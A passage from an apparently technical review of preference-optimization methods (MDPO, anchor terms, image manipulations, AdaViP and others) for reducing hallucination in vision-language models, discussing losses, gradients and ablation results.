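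The response can become less probable under the original image even though every step includes a push to raise that probability. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the response's log-probability under the original and manipulated images. A small step along $g - g'$ changes the log-probability under the original image in proportion to $\lVert g\rVert^2 - g \cdot g'$, which is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and $g'$ is sufficiently larger. The directions are likely to be similar when the images are. After some training, $g'$ also tends to be larger, because the response is less probable under the manipulated image and less probable responses tend to have larger gradients. Wang and colleagues observed falling likelihoods in ordinary DPO and added an anchor term to MDPO to counter them.

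### Sensitivity, correct use and true answers

A low loss on a training pair means that the trained model's probability for the response depends more on which of the two images it receives than the reference model's does, and that the change is in the intended direction. The model may still not have learned to check for a sink, and it may still describe kitchens inaccurately.

Zhang and colleagues measured sensitivity and correctness separately in a model that uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours. They paired slides from different patients with the same type of cancer and the same collection site, where only one slide showed a finding such as necrosis (dead tissue). Their sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's answer probabilities for the two slides. If the model gives "present"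 a probability of 0.7 on one slide and 0.4 on the other, and "absent" the rest, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The score is the same whichever slide actually shows the finding.

Directional accuracy detects that mistake. It is measured on pairs where the model changes its answer and one of the two answers is correct for the slide with the finding. The score is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the correct answer for that slide, so changes unrelated to the finding would score 50%.

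The researchers compared several methods by training the same starting model for 2,000 more steps with each. To imitate MDPO, they created the manipulated images by removing the disease-related parts of each slide. Their own method, Pair-DPO, used two real slides with opposite findings, each with its own correct answer.

| Training | Sensitivity | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.072 | 59.1% |
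| Correct answers only | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Correct answers and MDPO-style pairs | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| Correct answers and real pairs | 0.108 | 65.5% |
| MDPO-style pairs only | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Real pairs only | 0.190 | 64.8% |

Training on MDPO-style pairs alone did not make the model more sensitive to real differences between slides. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to traces left by the removal, which let the model tell the images apart without examining the tissue. The results fit that explanation, but the comparison with Pair-DPO doesn't isolate it, because Pair-DPO also differs in using a correct answer for the second slide. A score combining accuracy with the benefit from seeing the slide rose slightly under MDPO-style training, from 12.7 to 13.9, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely.

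The last row is more informative about what sensitivity means. Training on real pairs alone multiplied sensitivity by 2.6, while directional accuracy rose by less than 6 points, with overlapping intervals. The model's answers responded much more to the slide, but perhaps only slightly more often in the right way. Tumour slides differ greatly from kitchen photographs, but there is no reason to expect sensitivity and directional accuracy to change together in general.

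A model can use the image correctly in this comparison and still give a false answer. For the pair with log ratios of +2 and −5, the image-contrast loss is still 0.40 if the toaster description has a log ratio of +6 given the original photograph. But the response comparison then has a reward difference of $0.1 \times (2-6) = -0.4$ and a loss of 0.91, which is worse than at the start. The model has learned to associate the correct description with the right photograph, but it has raised the probability of the false description by a larger factor.

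To guard against this, the comparison has to include the rejected response, as the Contextual Preference Gain of Ko and colleagues does. If the full and degraded inputs differ only in the image, the gain equals $u$ for the correct response minus $u$ for the rejected response, so it grows only when restoring the image helps the correct response more than the rejected one.

### When the manipulation leaves the response true

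The loss treats the original image as the better match in every pair, even when the manipulation changes nothing that the response mentions. Suppose the manipulated image is the kitchen photograph without a strip of ceiling. The refrigerator, oven and sink are all still there, so the description is still true. A model that gave it the same probability under both images would be correct, but its loss would be 0.69 and its gradient weight one half. Training would therefore teach it to give the description a lower probability when the strip of ceiling is missing.

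The loss can be defended for manipulations that remove evidence. Wang and colleagues require only that the response be more compatible with the original image, not that it be false for the other one. If blur makes the sink hard to recognise, a careful observer would be less confident that there is one. But this justifies only a limited drop in confidence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair still has a weight of 0.33 after the response's likelihood ratio between the two images has grown by a factor of about 1,100. A mild blur cannot justify a change that large, and the missing ceiling justifies no change at all.

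How much this matters depends on the mix of pairs. Random crops sometimes remove an object named in the response, and those pairs provide the intended signal. The other pairs teach the model to respond to cropping itself. The damage would probably appear on ordinary photographs that are blurred, rotated or tightly framed, where the model may have learned to assign too little probability to correct descriptions.

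### When most of the words do not depend on the image

A related difficulty is that long answers can include statements whose truth doesn't depend on the image. Luo and colleagues generated one training answer about the fruit in a picture of a kitchen. The answer includes the claims that fruit provides vitamins, minerals and fibre, and that its presence suggests the owner values healthy eating. Their manipulations include blurring and pixelating the picture, which don't change whether the claim about nutrients is true.

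Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so does $u$:

$$u = \beta \sum_t d_t, \qquad d_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid m,x,y_{<t})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid m',x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid m',x,y_{<t})}$$

If neither model's probability for "vitamins" depends on the image, the word's $d_t$ cancels to zero and adds nothing to $u$, so such words are harmless at the start of training. Even words for visible things may contribute little once the answer has named them, because the model can predict a second mention of fruit from the first.

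But training can make these words depend on the image. In an answer of 60 tokens, 6 might name something visible. Raising $d_t$ by 0.5 for each of those 6 adds 3 to the sum, and raising it by 0.1 for each of the other 54 adds 5.4. The total is 8.4 and $u$ is 0.84, which looks like good progress, but 64% of it comes from words that have nothing to do with the picture. The model could achieve this by becoming slightly less fluent whenever an image is blurred.

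*GAW-PO* (2026) similarly criticizes standard DPO for counting every token of a rejected response equally, whether or not that token is the reason for the rejection. It weights the tokens instead. Deng and colleagues edit one detail of an image, then score only the tokens that describe that detail when they compare two responses to a single image. The same restriction would suit the image-contrast loss if the developer knows which words the manipulation affects, which is often not the case for a random crop.

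### Similar methods with different comparisons

The word "contrastive" also describes the pretraining of image encoders such as CLIP, which produces one vector for each image and one for each text, and brings matching vectors closer together than mismatched ones. The image-contrast loss is similar in form, since it also favors the right pairing of image and text over a wrong one. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that contrastive learning works on distances between representations, whereas DPO changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. The image-contrast loss also changes output probabilities, and it can do so without changing the encoder, which Zhang and colleagues kept frozen. With a frozen encoder, the loss can train the language model to make better use of the encoder's vectors, but it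 can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost.

Some methods also use distorted images to produce a rejected response. In the table below, $\tilde y$ is a response the model generates from a distorted image.

| Method | Preferred side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| Response-contrast loss | $y$ given $m$ | $y'$ given $m$ |
| Image-contrast loss | $y$ given $m$ | $y$ given $m'$ |
| POVID, noise stage | $y$ given $m$ | $\tilde y$ given $m'$ |
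| BPO | $y$ given $m$ | $\tilde y$ given $m$ |

The example of the knife, plate and fork comes from POVID. Zhou and colleagues use both mistakes that GPT-4V inserted into existing answers and mistakes that the model being trained makes itself. To produce the second kind, they add noise to the image during training and take the model's most probable token at each position, always supplying the preceding words of the correct response. "Fork" can replace "plate" in this way. The loss then lowers the probability of the resulting response given the noisy image, so the two sides of the comparison differ in both text and image.

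For that noisy picture, the image-contrast loss makes the correct "plate" less likely, while POVID makes the false "fork" less likely, which discourages the model from relying on its language prior when the image is unclear. But most tokens that the model produces from the noisy image match the correct response, and at those positions POVID also compares the same word under two images. With both kinds of rejected response, POVID lowered the response-level CHAIR score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 66.8% to 31.8%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

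Pi and colleagues' Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO) produces rejected responses by adding noise to the image encoder's vectors instead of the picture. In one of their examples, the word "bear" becomes less likely as the noise increases, until common words such as "person" and "man" are more likely. BPO also has the language model insert errors into correct answers. Training then compares each rejected response with the correct one given the original image, so BPO is ordinary DPO with specially prepared data. With BPO, the response-level hallucination rate of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench fell from 45.9% to 31.9%.

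Pi and colleagues also tested whether the noise helps. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual ability, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 31.7 before training, 32.4 after training with rejected responses it generated from clean images, and 34.3 after training with ones it generated from noisy images. The noise seems to produce more useful mistakes, although MM-Vet does not measure hallucination specifically. Because both responses share an image, the text part of the reward does not cancel, so a model may still learn to recognise the rejected responses by their typical objects and phrasing.

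More recent work also uses images to construct training examples. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) uses synthetic images to help build the response pairs, but uses only the original image in training. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason before they answer, using altered images and prompts to provoke hallucinated reasoning that serves as rejected examples.

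## The anchor term that keeps the correct response likely

The response-contrast and image-contrast losses can both fall while the correct response loses probability, so MDPO also includes an anchor term. It penalises the model when the correct response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Several later methods include the same term, so when they outperform ordinary DPO, some of the improvement may come from the anchor rather than from comparing images.

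### How a preferred response loses probability

The problem also occurs in ordinary DPO, though the most detailed analysis concerns text-only models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest experiment, they trained models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while other words, including "Yes", became more likely.

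A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. If "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one, a DPO step moves the state towards the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never". If both vectors encode negation, that shared part largely cancels, and the remaining movement can make unrelated or even opposite words more likely.

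For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that predicts how much the preferred response will lose. If $H$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response and $H'$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$H \cdot H' - \lVert H \rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher scores contribute more to the drop in probability. An image-contrast step lowers the probability of the correct response when $g \cdot g' > \lVert g \rVert^2$, a condition with the same form as the score. Razin and colleagues analysed two responses to one prompt, so their result applies to image pairs only by analogy. But if the analogy holds, the risk is high, because both sides of an image comparison contain the same response and often nearly the same picture. A hard negative would then help the model learn the relevant detail but also push the probability of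 the correct response down more strongly.

The likelihood of the correct response falls further in some experiments than in others. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on held-out text data. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of InternVL3, an open multimodal model, during DPO. The reward of the preferred responses rose, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected ones fell to about −25. Huang and colleagues argue that this decline makes the model rely on its language prior instead of visual evidence. However, with their $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward of +2 means a log ratio of +20, so the preferred responses were less likely than at their peak but still far more likely than under the reference model.

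### The anchor loss and its gradient

The anchor term applies the sigmoid to a single implicit reward instead of a difference between two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \delta\big)$$

The anchor value $\delta$ is the reward at which the loss equals $\log 2$. Wang and colleagues set it to 0, which corresponds to a response exactly as likely as under the reference model. The term does separate the two cases that the image-contrast loss treats alike, again with $\beta = 0.1$:

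| Log ratio, original image | Log ratio, manipulated image | Image-contrast loss | Implicit reward, original image | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| −3 | −10 | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The two losses sum to 1.00 for the first row and 1.26 for the second, so training now favors the model that has kept the correct description likely.

Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the reward to be positive, but it is only a soft penalty. Its gradient is

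$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(m,x,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)$$

The weight $\sigma(\delta - \hat r)$ is 0.57 for the description that has lost probability and 0.45 for the one that has gained it, so the upward push is only about a quarter stronger for the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratio would have to fall to −22 for the weight to reach 0.9.

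Over the usual range, the anchor thus acts much like supervised fine-tuning on the correct response with a weight of about $\beta/2$, or 0.05. It raises the response's probability even when that probability has not fallen, so an improvement from the anchor could come from imitating good answers as well as from preventing a fall in their likelihood.

At the start of training, the anchor adds half as much again to the existing upward push. The response-contrast and image-contrast losses each raise the correct response with a weight of one half, and the anchor does so with the same weight. If $h$ is the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability, a first step on one example changes the log-probability of the correct response in proportion to

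$$3\lVert g\rVert^2 - g\cdot g' - g\cdot h$$

Removing the anchor changes the 3 to a 2. The correct response can lose probability either way, but the average of $g \cdot g'$ and $g \cdot h$ must exceed $1.5\lVert g\rVert^2$ with the anchor and only $\lVert g\rVert^2$ without it.

### How much of the gain comes from the anchor

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with DPO and each combination of the two additional losses. The last column gives response-level CHAIR on Object HalBench.

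| Added to DPO | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| Image contrast | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Both | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The anchor lowered response-level CHAIR by 4.0 points on its own and by 7.3 points when added to the image contrast. The image contrast lowered CHAIR by 10.0 points on its own and by 13.3 points when added to the anchor. If we average the two estimates for each loss, the anchor accounts for about a third of the 17.3-point improvement in CHAIR and about 40% of the improvement in the MMHal-Bench rating.

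The two losses together improved CHAIR by 3.3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This is weak evidence that they reinforce each other, because with 300 images each rate has a standard error of almost three points.

The anchor looks more important in SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, whose paired loss ranks the correct responses to two similar images under each image in turn. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with the full method, with parts removed, and with DPO alone:

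| Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 49.0% | 12.9% | 71.3% |
| Full SymMPO | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |
| Without the paired loss | 50.0% | 18.1% | 81.7% |
| Without the anchor | 59.4% | 21.6% | 79.5% |

Removing the anchor added hallucinations on 16 of the 96 MMHal-Bench questions and left the model worse than DPO alone. With the anchor but not the paired loss, the model did no better than DPO, so the two seem to help only in combination on this benchmark. On AMBER's yes/no questions, however, the model kept most of its improvement over DPO when either one was removed.

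Much of the difference in MMHal-Bench results may be due to chance. SymMPO also includes a small term that keeps the preference margins for the two images similar, with a weight of 0.0001. Even if those margins differed by 20 log units, the term would add only 0.04 to the loss. Yet removing it raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 54.2%, a difference of 11 questions. If such a small change in training can have that effect, the rates probably vary considerably between training runs.

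Deng and colleagues tested the anchors in IC-VCO, which shows the model both images in one prompt. Their overall score averages five benchmarks of hallucination and visual ability. Removing the anchors lowered it from 63.35 to 61.15, more than removing any other component they tested. Ordinary DPO on the same data scored 60.40, so removing the anchors eliminated about three quarters of IC-VCO's lead over DPO.

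The scores for individual question types suggest that the anchors preserve abilities the model already had. Without them, accuracy fell from 82.24% to 77.81% on AMBER's attribute questions and from 94.15% to 89.83% on the CRPE benchmark's object-existence questions. Both results are below the model's scores before any training (79.97% and 92.01%) and close to those of ordinary DPO. Removing the anchors raised AMBER's relation score from 70.47% to 73.56% but lowered CRPE's.

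*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents OPA-DPO, which combines a response comparison, an image contrast and an anchor. In an ablation, removing the anchor had little effect on object hallucination. The response-level rate on Object HalBench rose from 13.0% to 14.3% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 16.3% to 17.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The effect on fluency was clearer. On AMBER, the share of responses that repeated a phrase or sentence without ending rose from 0.6% to 6.7% for the smaller model and from 0.8% to 4.6% for the larger one.

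Yang and colleagues may have found this partly because they first fine-tuned the model on the correct responses and used the fine-tuned version as the reference model, which would leave less for the anchor to add. But Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned first and still found a large effect. The type of task may matter too, since their benchmarks consist mainly of short-answer questions, whereas Object HalBench and the generative part of AMBER use free-form descriptions.

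An experiment with audio also supports using the anchor. Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, applied MDPO to multiple-choice questions about recordings, using altered audio in place of altered images. Accuracy was 71.4% with all three losses, 68.9% without the audio contrast and 64.0% without the anchor. The correct response in this task is a single letter, so the anchor directly trains the model to give the right answer. This could make the anchor far more useful here than in training on long descriptions, where most tokens are ordinary prose.

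### Anchors on the rejected response and the manipulated image

If raising the correct response helps, lowering the alternatives below their starting likelihood might help as well. Wang and colleagues tried this on Bunny by adding anchors with the opposite sign:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(m,x,y')\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, these terms penalise the model when the rejected response, or the correct response given the manipulated image, becomes more likely than under the reference model.

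| Anchors | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| Correct and rejected responses | 2.98 | 39% | 29.3% |
| Both responses and the manipulated image | 2.85 | 40% | 34.7% |

The anchor on the rejected response made little difference. DPO already lowers that response's likelihood. Results changed by about three questions on MMHal-Bench and seven descriptions on Object HalBench, with one benchmark improving and the other getting worse.

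Adding the anchor on the manipulated image raised response-level CHAIR by another 5.4 points, which cancelled the benefit of the original anchor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra terms complicate training. Another possible reason is that the description is often still true of the cropped image. Unlike the image-contrast loss, the extra anchor penalises any rise in the description's likelihood given the crop, even if its likelihood given the original image rises more. Wang and colleagues did not test this anchor without the one on the rejected response, so its separate effect is unknown.

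Huang and colleagues took the opposite approach and weakened the downward push. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \alpha\,\hat r(m,x,y')\big)$$

The factor shrinks once the gap between the two rewards reaches a target that grows with the length of the responses. With this loss, the reward of the preferred responses settled near +10 instead of +2, and the gap was slightly larger than under DPO. On POPE, the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 with this loss. An additional term may therefore not be needed to protect the correct response, although Huang and colleagues did not compare their loss with an anchor.

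### Separating the anchor from the image comparison

The ablations by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues are the most useful for judging the image-contrast loss, because they remove that loss while keeping the anchor. Adding the image contrast to a model trained with the anchor lowered the response-level hallucination rate from 40.3% to 27.0% for Bunny, from 14.7% to 13.0% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and from 21.3% to 16.3% for the larger one. The anchor therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement. The SymMPO and IC-VCO results show that an anchor can matter a great deal, but those methods compare images differently, so their results don't show how much the anchor would contribute relative to the image-contrast loss.

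Even the ablations that keep the anchor don't show whether the image-contrast loss helps by comparing images or by making the correct response more likely under the original image. The loss does both, so removing it takes away the comparison and some of the pressure to increase that response's probability. A better control would replace the image contrast with a second copy of the anchor. At the start of training, this would push the correct response's probability up exactly as strongly as the full method does, without using a manipulated image. If the full method still reduced hallucination more, the difference could be attributed to the comparison.

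The reason the anchor helps is also unclear, because the ablation tables report benchmark scores but not the likelihood of the correct responses. When Razin and colleagues trained text-only models to refuse unsafe requests, removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented a drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term on preferred responses to the preference loss. In multimodal models, researchers could test the anchor against a penalty that applies only when the correct response is less likely than under the reference model. If the penalty worked as well as the usual anchor, the benefit would come from preventing a fall in likelihood, but if it worked much less well, the benefit would more likely come from imitating the correct responses.

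## Choosing the manipulated image

How developers make the manipulated image matters a great deal, because an image-contrast loss rewards a model for responding to any difference between the two images, whether a missing sink or only blur.

In the MDPO paper, Wang and colleagues require the manipulated image to meet two conditions. It must differ from the original in a way that makes the correct response less appropriate. It must also be similar enough to the original to serve as a hard negative, a rejected example that the model can tell from the correct one only by checking the relevant detail. A photograph of a beach fails the second condition because the model can see that the kitchen description is false without looking for a sink. A copy of the kitchen with a slightly darker ceiling fails the first because the description is still true.

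Deng and colleagues express the ideal by treating an image as a function of the detail in question ($c$), the rest of the contents ($C$), and conditions such as style and lighting ($U$).

$$m = f(c, C, U), \qquad m' = f(c', C, U)$$

In the ideal pair, only $c$ changes, so the sink disappears while the oven, the worktop and the light stay the same. Most manipulations in use fall short of this in different ways.

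### What common manipulations change

Cropping is the most common manipulation, and its effect depends on how much of the picture remains. Cutting the sky from a photograph of "a dog on the sand", for example, leaves the description true.

A randomly placed crop that keeps a picture's proportions and 15% of its area has sides $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$ times the original's. A small object in the exact centre stays in about 40% of such crops, and one a quarter of the way in from two edges stays in about 17%. If the crop removes 15% of the area, its sides are 0.92 times the original's and it always contains any small object more than 8% of the way in from every edge, so a crop this mild seldom makes a description false.

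Rotating an image keeps every object but changes where objects appear relative to each other. If a cup is to the left of a plate, rotating the image by 80 degrees puts the cup almost directly above or below the plate, so "left of" becomes false, at least for a viewer who judges by the frame. After a 10-degree rotation, "left of" is still true. A claim such as "there is a dog" stays true at any angle, so rotation is poorly suited to reducing object hallucination.

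The table applies both demands to the manipulations that researchers have tried.

| Manipulated image | Effect on the correct response | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crop | Usually still true | Nearly everything |
| Severe crop | Often loses its evidence | Style and part of the scene |
| Rotation | Positions may become false, objects do not | All the contents |
| Noise or blur | Harder to verify, small details first | Layout and large shapes |
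| Partial mask | Loses its evidence if the mask covers a named object | Everything outside the mask |
| Black image | Loses all its evidence | Nothing |
| Random image | Almost always false | At most, being a photograph |
| Nearest neighbour from the dataset | False only if the scenes differ in a named detail | The type of scene |
| Synthetic image from a caption of the original | Often still true, if the caption was accurate | The rough contents |
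| Local edit | False if the edit contradicts a claim in it | Nearly everything else |

The nearest neighbour of a kitchen photograph may be another kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink. A synthetic image has a similar problem if the generator works from an accurate caption, because it draws the objects that the correct response mentions.

### MDPO's comparison and its unclear crop

Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Bunny with four kinds of manipulated image and kept the rest of MDPO the same. The first row of the table repeats the result for DPO and the anchor without any image contrast.

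| Manipulated image | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Response-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| Random image | 2.81 | 46% | 40.7% |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 42% | 33.7% |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 2.82 | 44% | 32.3% |

MoCo v2 is a method for training image encoders. It alters photographs in ways that tend to preserve their content, because the encoder should treat each altered copy as the same picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that these copies may not be clearly worse than the originals, and that random images are too easy to identify.

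The comparison with the first row supports their view of random images, at least for descriptions. On Object HalBench, contrasting the original with a random image did no better than leaving the contrast out. It did help on MMHal-Bench, perhaps because paying attention to the general scene helps a model answer some of those questions. The benchmark has only 96 questions, though, which is too few to be sure.

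The 0–20% crop beat random images by 13.7 points of CHAIR, or 41 of the 300 descriptions, which is well outside sampling error. Its lead over the MoCo alterations was 5.3 points, or 16 descriptions, which could be partly due to chance because each rate has a standard error of almost three points.

It isn't clear how much of the image the best crop kept. The paper describes it as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean either keeping or removing less than a fifth of the picture. It also says that these crops contain "insufficient visual information", which fits the first reading, and that they have "parts erased", which fits the second at least as well. Feng and colleagues describe MDPO's manipulated image as completely uninformative, which suggests they understood the crop to be severe.

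The two readings lead to opposite advice. If the range is the area kept, the most severe crop worked best, and it often removed named objects. If the range is the area removed, the mildest crop worked best, although it would leave most descriptions true. The first reading seems more plausible, because pairs that seldom differ in any named object seem unlikely to reduce hallucination so much. But the paper's text is ambiguous, so anyone reproducing MDPO should take the range from the released code.

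### Three comparisons with other rankings

In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four image manipulations on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. IRIS trains a model on its own responses without an outside judge. The model writes five responses to each prompt, scores them with its own implicit rewards, and uses the best and worst as a preference pair. The score penalises a response whose reward is higher without the image than with it. Training combines DPO, an image contrast and an anchor. A second round repeats the process with responses from the improved model.

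The table gives the share of AMBER responses with a false object after each round, and the object-level CHAIR score at the end.

| Manipulated image | Round 1 | Round 2 | CHAIR after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.9% | 19.3% | 3.9% |
| Random | 20.4% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Crop | 18.6% | 15.7% | 3.2% |
| Noise | 17.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |

The share was 25.4% without the image contrast, so all four manipulations helped, and noise helped most. Li and colleagues made the noisy images by stopping halfway through a 1,000-step noising process. With the standard schedule, this multiplies the pixel values by about 0.28 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.96, so little more than the large shapes can remain visible.

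Noise gained most of its lead over crops in the second round. After the first round, the lead was 1.1 points, which is within sampling error. The second round trains on responses from the first round's model, so a small early advantage can grow even if it arose by chance.

PEA-DPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, uses masks. It covers a random 9% of the image, repeats this 30 times, and keeps the version whose CLIP vector is least similar to that of the original. The selection is meant to find the mask that removes the most important content. Feng and colleagues compared it with four alternatives, also on LLaVA-1.5:

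| Manipulated image | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER responses with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 9% mask | 3.03 | 36% | 10.3% |
| Random blocks, 30% masked | 2.64 | 42% | 14.1% |
| Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 46% | 12.5% |
| Crop | 2.69 | 42% | 11.3% |
| Black | 2.90 | 41% | 12.3% |

They explain that random blocks, rotations and crops leave too much of the key content in place, and that a black image removes too much. This doesn't account well for the random blocks, which cover more than three times as much of the picture as the selected mask. If the amount of missing content were decisive, the blocks should have done better. It may matter more that the selected mask covers something important.

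In an ablation from the same paper, a version apparently trained on the response comparison alone had a rating of 2.81 and a hallucination rate of 38% on MMHal-Bench. If that reading of the table is right, training with crops, rotations or random blocks gave worse results on this benchmark than training with no image comparison.

Liu and colleagues compared five kinds of image with both SymMPO and MDPO, and report the results as plots. Nearest neighbours, noisy images and synthetic images worked better than black images and crops. SymMPO did better than MDPO with every kind except black images. Unlike MDPO, SymMPO also needs a correct response for the second image, and a black image has nothing to describe. A nearest neighbour that fits the first description fairly well, such as a picture of another kitchen, is a poor choice for MDPO, but SymMPO can still learn from the differences between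 the two images' descriptions.

The four comparisons are more consistent than their rankings suggest. Crops beat random images in both experiments that tested them together (MDPO and IRIS), and noise beat crops in both experiments that tested that pair (IRIS and SymMPO). The results differ mainly on how well crops work and on black images, which came second on MMHal-Bench in the PEA-DPO experiment but did poorly elsewhere.

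Some of this disagreement is over words, since "crop" covers several operations. Liu and colleagues kept half the width and half the height, so their crops always contained the midpoint of the picture. An object in the centre therefore never disappeared completely, which may be one reason their crops did poorly. The IRIS and PEA-DPO papers don't give the size of their crops.

The losses also differ. In MDPO and IRIS, the pressure to widen the log-probability gap between the two images weakens as that gap grows relative to the reference model. The version of PEA-DPO that Feng and colleagues tested has no reference model and applies constant pressure until the average log-probability per token is 4.5 higher with the original image than with the manipulated one, which makes each token about 90 times as likely on average. Hardly any manipulation could justify such a gap for words like "a" and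 "with". The best manipulated images for a loss that requires this gap may therefore differ from the best ones for a loss that accepts a smaller gap.

In each paper, the manipulation the proposed method uses by default scored best or among the best. The researchers may have tuned their other settings around it, or made it the default because it scored well. Choosing a manipulation on the same benchmark used to evaluate the final method makes that manipulation look somewhat better than it is.

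### Learning to recognise damage

Cropping, masking or adding noise damages only the manipulated image, so damage identifies that image in every pair, whereas a particular missing object, such as a sink, does so in only some. Deng and colleagues object that a model can therefore lower the loss by rejecting images that look wrong, without learning to check the details that the response mentions. They raise the same objection to retrieved and synthetic images, whose backgrounds and style differ from the original's.

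A model that learns this shortcut makes correct responses less likely when it detects image damage. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, perhaps incoherent text or remarks about picture quality. Neither would appear in a benchmark of clean photographs.

Some evidence suggests that manipulated images are easy to reject. In *AdaViP*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the log-probabilities that an untrained LLaVA-1.5 gave to two kinds of rejected example. One paired the correct response with an image that had an object removed, and the other paired an incorrect response with the original image. The first kind was already less likely, and they conclude that models can dismiss manipulated images more easily. However, the difference may come from the text, because the two kinds contain different responses and a model usually gives high probability to an incorrect response it wrote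 itself.

Deng and colleagues found that models learned to rank examples with synthetic images more accurately than examples with carefully edited ones. The synthetic examples were easier, but the result doesn't show which cue made them easier. It could be style, or that the synthetic scenes differ from the originals in more of their contents.

The IRIS results count against the strongest version of the objection. Black images are as easy to recognise as any manipulation could be, yet using them lowered the share of responses with a false object from 25.4% to 19.3%. Part of this drop could come from the loss's extra push toward the correct response under the original image, which acts like a second anchor. Noise images give the same push at the start of training, but they lowered the share to 11.3%. So easy negatives seem to help a little, and the choice of image also matters a good deal.

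A simple control could test for the shortcut directly by masking an irrelevant part of the original image and putting an equally large mask over the sink in the manipulated one. Both images would then be damaged, and they would differ only in where the mask is. Researchers could also measure how much the probability of a correct description falls when the damage leaves the description true. None of the four comparisons includes either test.

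### Removing what the response mentions

Lu and colleagues try to make the manipulated image look undamaged. AdaViP chains several vision models together:

1. A tagging model lists the kinds of object in the picture, such as refrigerator, oven and sink.
2. A detector draws a box around each one, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
3. An inpainting model removes one kind of object at a time and fills the hole with plausible background, which gives one candidate image for each tag.
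4. CLIP compares each candidate with the sentences of the correct response, and the method keeps the candidate that matches them least.

PEA-DPO compares its candidates only with the original image, so it may mask something the response never mentions. AdaViP compares its candidates with the response, so the object it removes is more likely to be one the response names. The filled area can still contain faint traces of the removed object. In the experiment on tumour slides, such traces were suspected to be why the model learned so little from image pairs made by removal.

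AdaViP also changes the loss. Instead of adding a response comparison and an image comparison, it asks for the correct response with the original image to beat both rejected examples at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r(m,x,y)}}{e^{\hat r(m,x,y)} + e^{\hat r(m',x,y)} + e^{\hat r(m,x,y')}}$$

The downward push then splits between the two rejected examples according to their implicit rewards. If the manipulated image has a reward of −3 and the rejected response has a reward of −1, the manipulated image receives $\sigma(-3+1)$, or 12%, of the push and the rejected response receives the other 88%. Training therefore concentrates on whichever example is harder to reject. In practice, the manipulated images' share fell quickly.

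Lu and colleagues compared this loss with plain DPO and with an equally weighted sum of the two comparisons. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER's yes/no questions. F1 combines precision and recall.
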